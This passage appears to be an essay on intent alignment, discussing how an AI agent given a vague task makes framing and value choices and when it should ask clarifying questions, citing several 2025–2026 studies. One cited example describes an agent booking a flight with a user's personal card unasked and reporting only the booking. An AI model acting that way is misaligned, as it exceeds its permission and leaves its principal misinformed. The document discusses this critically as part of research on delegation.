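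Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, wrote about a narrower aim in 2024 and 2025. He expects people to want a very capable AI to follow instructions, because they won't trust it to infer their unstated intentions. Before such an AI tried to cure cancer, people would discuss with it how it understood the goal and which methods it would use, and they would talk again before it carried out its plan. The principal would settle much of the frame in these conversations. One reader replied that the owner of an obedient AI would soon want it to have common sense too, and that if she also wanted it to understand her deeper wishes, following her surface wishes would lead it to those.

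The reply explains well how intent alignment could grow to cover more of a frame, but it works only as long as the owner has deeper wishes to find. The undecided owner's deepest wishes still don't settle which of two plans the agent should choose. The defender can say, correctly by Christiano's definition, that the agent is aligned whichever plan it picks. But that doesn't make the values behind plan B hers, and much of the reason for wanting intent alignment was to keep such choices with the principal.

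Others conclude that an agent needs good values of its own. If something besides the principal's wishes has to settle the choice, sound judgement about what is good seems better than an accidental taste. An agent with good values would also consider people other than the principal. The contented owner would be pleased with plan A, but it employs two fewer people than plan C, and that could still be unfair to them. Greater capability won't supply these values by itself. OpenAI makes this point when explaining why it writes rules at all: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

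Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, cautions that even complete agreement about morality would leave other legitimate demands on an AI, such as doing what its user intended. He imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every AI. The Jones family sends one of these machines to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. It has gone to build wells and hand out medicine, because according to the theory, helping the people in greatest need always comes before running errands for comfortable families.

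Herd worries instead that an AI would have to be extremely competent to work out what humanity wants, because people agree that humanity should survive but want very different things beyond that. A person can also tell an instruction-following AI to shut down so that its makers can correct it, but humanity's values contain no instruction that specific.

Neither objection has much force against an agent that uses its own values only to choose among plans its principal would accept. It would still do the shopping, and would still stop when she told it to. But good values may not settle the choice either, because decent people could prefer plan B, which employs eight people, or plan C, which lets an overworked woman rest. The agent would then need some other way to choose.

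A third view is that a frame is faithful if it falls within the range the principal has authorised, and that choosing within that range still involves value choices. This view explains the case of the contented owner better than premise 4 does. If she has left the choice to the agent, plan A is faithful even though her wishes don't single it out. The view also keeps what was right in premise 4, which is that she didn't choose plan A herself. She is responsible for giving the permission, but the agent, or whoever trained it, still supplied the preference for profit.

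On this view, a model's taste matters more when many people use the model, as with the 200 booksellers who asked for research. If one owner's agent breaks a tie in favour of events, she is no worse off by her own standards than if it had tossed a coin. But if the model breaks every such tie the same way, no undecided owner gets plan C, even though each agent has stayed within its instructions.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as permission. Agency law recognises implied permission, so an owner can authorise things she never thought about if a reasonable agent would understand her that way. If implied permission is enough, most sensible frames for "improve my bookshop" are faithful and premise 4 is false. A stricter view is that she must know roughly what she is leaving open. Premise 4 would then hold in a weaker form, in which a choice of frame is faithful only if the principal's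 wishes determine it or she has knowingly left it to the agent. The undecided owner had no idea that her three-word request would settle how many people she employs, so on the stricter view plan B was not a faithful choice.

The stricter view seems right for large choices like this one, because otherwise an owner could give away more authority just by writing a shorter brief. It would be absurd for small choices, such as the layout of a spreadsheet, which nobody wants to authorise. Under the stricter view, the boutique was fairly clearly faithful, even if Luna chose it out of taste, because Andon Labs knew it was leaving the kind of shop open when it told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space. The permission doesn't extend as easily to hiding from job applicants that their manager would be an AI. The founders hadn't mentioned this, and the applicants, whose interests were at stake,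 hadn't agreed to it.

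## Asking the principal to choose the frame

The undecided owner's agent could have told her how much her request left open and asked which plan she wanted. If she had then chosen plan B, or knowingly left the choice to the agent, plan B would have been faithful even on the stricter view of permission. OpenAI and Anthropic already tell their models to check with users when a request is unclear. But the owner delegated the work to save time, and answering questions takes time, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking.

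### The value of an answer

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. An agent should ask a question when

(expected value with the answer) − (expected value of the best guess) > cost of asking

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the owner wants profit, a 0.3 chance that she wants a meeting place for the town and a 0.2 chance that she wants more free time. A plan built on the right frame is worth 100 to her, and a plan built on a wrong one is worth 20. If the agent doesn't ask, its options are worth:

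- profit: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 20) = 60
- meeting place: (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 20) = 44
- free time: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 20) = 36

If the agent guesses the frame, its best guess is profit, which is worth 60. If the owner tells it the right frame, it can build the right plan whichever frame she names, which is worth 100. Her answer is therefore worth up to 40, and the agent should ask her when the interruption would set her back by less than that.

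A narrower question is worth less. If the agent asks only whether she mainly wants profit, she says yes half the time and gets a plan worth 100. If she says no, the agent guesses that she wants a meeting place. That guess is right with probability 0.6, so the plan is worth 68 on average. The expected value is 84, so this question is worth 24. After a "no", asking her to choose between the other two frames would be worth another 32.

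If p is the probability that the best guess is right, R is the value of the right frame and W is the value of a wrong one, a full answer is worth

(1 − p) × (R − W)

An agent that is 95% sure that profit is the right frame gains only 4 by asking, so it shouldn't ask if the question itself loses 5. This calculation puts numbers on Christiano's advice about when to ask, which he gives in his apples and oranges example.

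In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply the rule. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is, considers possible answers to several questions, and asks the most valuable question if its estimated value exceeds the penalty for asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was very high. In a test that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, an agent that followed the rule scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while one that never asked scored 0.

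### Missing wishes and missing frames

The calculation assumes that the owner already has a right frame in mind and that a question only reveals it. Tests of how agents ask questions often make the same assumption. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays the user and is told "You know what you meant". If the agent asks about something outside that meaning, the simulated user replies that the question is irrelevant. The undecided owner would more likely reply that she hadn't thought about it.

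If she forms her preference while answering, she might say "profit" when the agent's question mentions the rent and "free time" when it mentions her 55-hour week. The agent would count either answer as worth 100, even though the wording of its question had determined which one she gave.

The formula can also undervalue a question. Suppose plans B and C would each be worth 70 to the undecided owner. Her answer can't lead to a plan worth more than 70, so the formula gives the question no value. But she may care about making the choice herself, and her answer would give the agent a permission it doesn't have.

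The calculation also fails when the right frame isn't on the agent's list. Perhaps the owner wants to hand the shop to her niece in three years, which calls for tidy accounts and a long lease. The agent has divided all its probability among profit, events and free time, so it expects her answer to lead to a plan worth 100. If it offers only those three options, she may pick profit as the closest match and get a plan worth 20. An agent that is 95% sure of profit won't ask, and recalculating with the same list will never reveal the mistake.

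An option marked "something else" would help, and an open question such as "What would you like the shop to be in five years?" might help more. But the agent can't easily predict the answers to an open question, so their value is harder to calculate. Dong and colleagues limited their agents to closed questions partly for this reason, and supplied the possible actions and questions in advance.

Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, give an example of a missing frame. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to reframe the problem of violence in Kings Cross, a nightlife district of Sydney. It suggested "complex urban dynamics", then "socio-environmental interactions", and later a "dynamic urban laboratory". It proposed managing the area like an event only after they told it to think of the district as a music festival. The authorities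 eventually took a similar approach. This was a single exchange with a model from early 2025, and the people asking already knew which frame they were looking for. Newer models may suggest more frames, but the owner still can't tell from a list of frames whether one is missing.

### How well agents ask

Agents often don't notice that there is anything to ask. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) altered 51 data-analysis tasks to make it unclear what the agent should predict. One task originally told the agent to predict the number of bicycles hired. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2" and told the agent to predict "value". Five agents chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of tasks, about the rate expected from guessing, and none ever mentioned the ambiguity.

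When the agents could ask one question, the answer recovered much of the lost performance. But they also asked about clear tasks when their instructions encouraged questions, and guessed silently on ambiguous ones when questions were discouraged. Someone reading an analysis based on a wrong guess would have no reason to suspect a problem, since it ran without errors and answered a sensible question. The agents ran on models from earlier in 2026, such as GPT-5.4, and newer models may be better at judging when to ask.

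*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests asking under more realistic conditions. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts tasks from online shopping and from retail and airline customer service. The simulated user's request leaves out or misstates part of what the user wants. Each question uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. The user's goal can also change without the user saying so, sometimes because the agent's question touched on the subject.

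| Tasks | Success without asking | Success with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 71.6% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 59.5% |

These results are for agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking helped most on the customer-service tasks, where the agent changes orders and bookings. On the shopping tasks, one method of choosing questions reduced success to 45.6%, well below the rate when the agent asked nothing. Users on those tasks disclosed less than half of the requirements they had left out, whichever method the agent used.

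Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent. Of the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what users asked for and what they wanted, so these mismatches are common outside simulations.

Drift-Bench++ can't show how well asking works for an undecided owner, because its users always want something definite. When their goal changes, they move from one complete set of requirements to another. The benchmark also has a fixed set of possible changes, so that agents aren't penalised for asking more. This makes the test fair, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether frequent questions make people's wishes less stable.

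*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a question more directly. An agent has to make a plan while a person holds some of the facts, and a program calculates how much worse the plan could be without each fact. This can identify useless questions exactly, but only because the program already has a standard for a good plan, which the bookseller's agent lacks because she hasn't decided between profit and free time.

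### Four ways to involve the owner

Asking at the start is only one way to let the owner influence the frame.

| Method | Example in the bookshop |
|---|---|
| Questions at the start | "Do you mainly want more profit, more events or more free time?" |
| Checkpoints during the work | The agent shows her a draft staff rota and waits for her approval |
| Agreed limits | The agent may spend £500 and reorder stock, but may not cut anyone's hours |
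| Several frames | The agent drafts plans A, B and C and reports how the results differ |

Questions at the start can prevent a week of work on the wrong problem, but the owner has to answer them when she knows least about her options. Suppose that only 70% of the time, the aim she names matches the plan she would choose after seeing the details. Acting on her answer then has an expected value of (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 20) = 76, so the question is worth 16 instead of 40.

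Checkpoints let her learn as the work goes on. Some people say they want this. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with distress. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. One person wanted it to act "autonomously" but also wrote, "I want to approve and review major changes".

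Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review or final approval for a person. People were asked how they would like the AI to do the task, not directly about approval, so more of them may want it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and an owner who likes the idea of approving major changes may like it less after many requests.

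*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts describing first-hand experience with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. A language model identified a value at stake in each post, such as autonomy or affordability, and judged whether the post described it as met. The value was judged met in 54.6% of all posts and 67.7% of those about approval points and other human oversight, but in only 29.4% of those about the effort of supervising the agent.

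The low figure isn't surprising, since people who write about supervision are often complaining about it. In a sample of posts read more closely, users were content with rules they had set before a run and with records they could check afterwards. One let the agent prepare marketing emails under the rule "nothing sends without a human". Users were annoyed when they had to answer requests during the run, as when one user's computer kept asking permission for things the user had already asked it to do.

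This favours agreed limits over frequent checkpoints, but the complaints were mostly about being asked to approve single actions. The bookseller might resent approving each supplier email and still welcome one message asking whether the shop should make a profit or serve the town. A checkpoint also comes too late for that choice if the agent settled on profit in its first hour. When the agent shows her the rota, she can change the hours but may not think to ask why the rota is designed to save wages.

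Limits protect her without interrupting her, but they only rule things out. Forbidding cuts to anyone's hours excludes plan A and leaves the agent to choose between B and C. Limits also can't cover problems nobody anticipated. In an example from Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent treats permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. It uses the user's personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. Long and Chilton also warn that a one-off permission can turn into a habit. If the user lets the agent use the card once and keeps accepting the suggestion, the user ends up lending the company money on every trip.

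Tomašev and colleagues apply to AI agents the management theory term "zone of indifference", which means the range of instructions a worker carries out without questioning them. An instruction can respect every limit and still be ambiguous, and each agent in a long chain may simply pass it on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to stop and query such an instruction, which means agents need to ask questions as well as observe limits.

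Working in several frames requires the least imagination from the owner, because she compares finished drafts instead of abstract aims. If the drafts let her choose reliably, they recover the 24 points that her uncertain answer lost in the earlier calculation. Agents make it easy to produce several drafts, as the experiments with many AI analysts on one dataset suggest. However, none of the studies above tested this method for choosing a frame. It also works better for plans than for actions, because an agent can draft three rotas in a few minutes but can't both dismiss two assistants and hire two more to compare the results. The owner also has to read three plans, and someone still has to decide which three to draft.

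These methods work best together. The agent could spend an hour on rough sketches, ask the owner to choose one, agree on limits with her for the chosen plan, and return only if something important changes. The sketches would help her make a more informed choice, and the limits would reduce later interruptions.

### Choosing the question is also framing

All four methods are open to the objection that the agent makes value judgements before the principal chooses. An agent that asks "Profit, events or free time?" has already decided to leave out keeping jobs and not to ask the staff. The decision to ask also depends on a value judgement. The agent estimated that a wrong frame would be worth 20 to the owner. If it had estimated 95, her answer would have been worth only 2.5, and it would have gone ahead without asking. But the owner should be the one to decide whether a lively shop is nearly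 as good for her as free weekends.

The agent could ask her for those values too, but it would first have to choose how to describe a lively shop and a free weekend so that she could compare them. If it asked her how to describe them, it would have to choose how to frame that question, as it would with any question that gave her a choice.

Sabbah and Li describe an imagined case in which these earlier choices do much to determine the final frame. A software firm's customers are losing interest in its app. The firm's team gives o3-mini customer feedback and market research, and the model lists three possible problems. The team explores the first and asks for other ways to frame it, then has the model frame the next most important problem. Unsure which frame to pursue, the team has the model invent 30 customers and simulate their reactions. The team then chooses the frame that the simulated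 customers prefer, which is about connecting the app to other tools.

Sabbah and Li present this as a good way to work, with people applying judgement at each stage, though they acknowledge that the team may have picked the first problem merely because it was good enough. Their example shows how people can make every final decision while a model supplies the options, the descriptions and even the customers. The firm is fictitious, so the example can't show whether real teams benefit.

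### Keeping the veto and losing the decision

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar division of power inside firms. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to overrule a subordinate but know too little to use it. If the subordinate's proposals are usually better than doing nothing, the manager does best to approve them, so the subordinate has real authority.

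The bookseller can end up in this position even with an agent that is trying to help her. Suppose leaving the shop as it is would be worth 10 to her, and she has no time to investigate alternatives. The agent presents one plan, and since even a plan built on the wrong frame is worth 20, she should approve it. An agent that always proposes the plan for profit gives her 60 on average, and one that favors free time gives her 36. She would approve either agent's plan, and might sincerely report that she made the final decision each time. Her veto protects her from plans worth less than 10, but the agent determines how much more than 10 she gets.

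The owner can recover real authority by learning about the alternatives, but this takes time. Aghion and Tirole listed overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are likely when an agent works quickly and produces more than anyone can read. What she can veto therefore matters. Approving forty separate steps may give her less control than choosing once among three short sketches, even though she makes far more decisions.

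### Why asking still helps

The regress objection would also apply to human advisers. A doctor who explains two treatments has to decide which risks to mention, and an architect has to decide which drawings to show. Few people conclude that doctors and architects should stop consulting their patients and clients. An adviser can leave an important choice to the patient or client while making smaller ones, and that person is better off for having made it.

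The same is true of the bookshop. Before the agent asks anything, an answer about the frame is worth 40. Once the owner has chosen profit, the choice between raising prices and opening longer might be worth 10, and the choice of which shelf to clear first might be worth 1. The agent can stop asking when another question would be more trouble to her than the answer is worth. The agent still makes some framing choices, but mostly ones she would find tiresome to make.

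The owner can also go beyond the agent's questions. She can reply that it has left out her niece. She can set a standing rule that it must always ask about jobs, so the agent no longer decides whether to raise them. Or she can have her accountant write the list of options. The accountant would also be framing the problem, but is less likely to share the agent's blind spots.

Asking doesn't always bring the agent's frame closer to what the principal wants. A leading question can move her away from a view she would have kept, and the method that did worse than asking nothing in Drift-Bench++ shows that poor questions can do more harm than good. But on the stricter view of permission, she needs to know only roughly what she is leaving open, and an agent can tell her that in a few sentences if it has noticed that there is a choice.

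### More capable agents bring new decisions

The owner may answer every question well and still find later that her answers don't cover what the agent is doing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains why this becomes more likely as agents improve. According to the paper, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options it has.

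One of their examples shows how accuracy and values trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She would gain 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but he sometimes values the contents at 4 more than she does and sometimes at 3 less. If he decides for her, she gains about 1.92 on average, slightly less than if she decides herself, because his extra information doesn't quite make up for his different values.

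In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in which boxes they can come across. Alice can come across three kinds, which yield 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the last kind closed, so if all kinds are equally common, she averages about 0.67 per box. Bob can also come across two other kinds, which yield 2.5 and 5 on average, so he averages 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob even though he is no better at deciding about any given box. Herrmann and colleagues use a more elaborate score, which also counts the gains each person misses, and reach the same verdicts in both examples.

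Greater reach can also make things worse, for example by giving the agent manipulation techniques that the principal doesn't have, or by getting it into high-stakes automated negotiations. A bookshop agent that can negotiate with forty landlords overnight has to decide whether the shop should leave its street, and may also have to decide whether to bluff the current landlord about leaving. The owner's instruction is still "improve my bookshop", but it now covers decisions that neither she nor an agent that could only edit spreadsheets would have faced.

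Herrmann and colleagues prove that the conditions for rationally handing over any decision at all are much stricter than those for handing over decisions of a particular kind. To hand over any decision, the owner would have to adopt the agent's preferences between options once she learned what it believed and valued. If she hands over only one kind of decision, she can tolerate larger differences in values, provided the agent is accurate enough about those decisions. "Order next month's cookery books" is delegation of a particular kind. "Improve my bookshop" gets closer to handing over any decision as the agent becomes able to do more. The proof assumes that the owner already has a consistent ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't cover what she should do when she is undecided.

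As an agent's reach grows, questions asked at the start become less useful, because the owner can't give instructions about decisions nobody has foreseen. Limits also help less, since a rule against cutting hours doesn't cover moving the shop. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in uncertain conditions people should step in when a problem arises, as well as at checkpoints fixed beforehand. OpenClaw users disliked being interrupted, so an agent would do well to interrupt only for new kinds of decisions, such as when it first considers giving up the lease.
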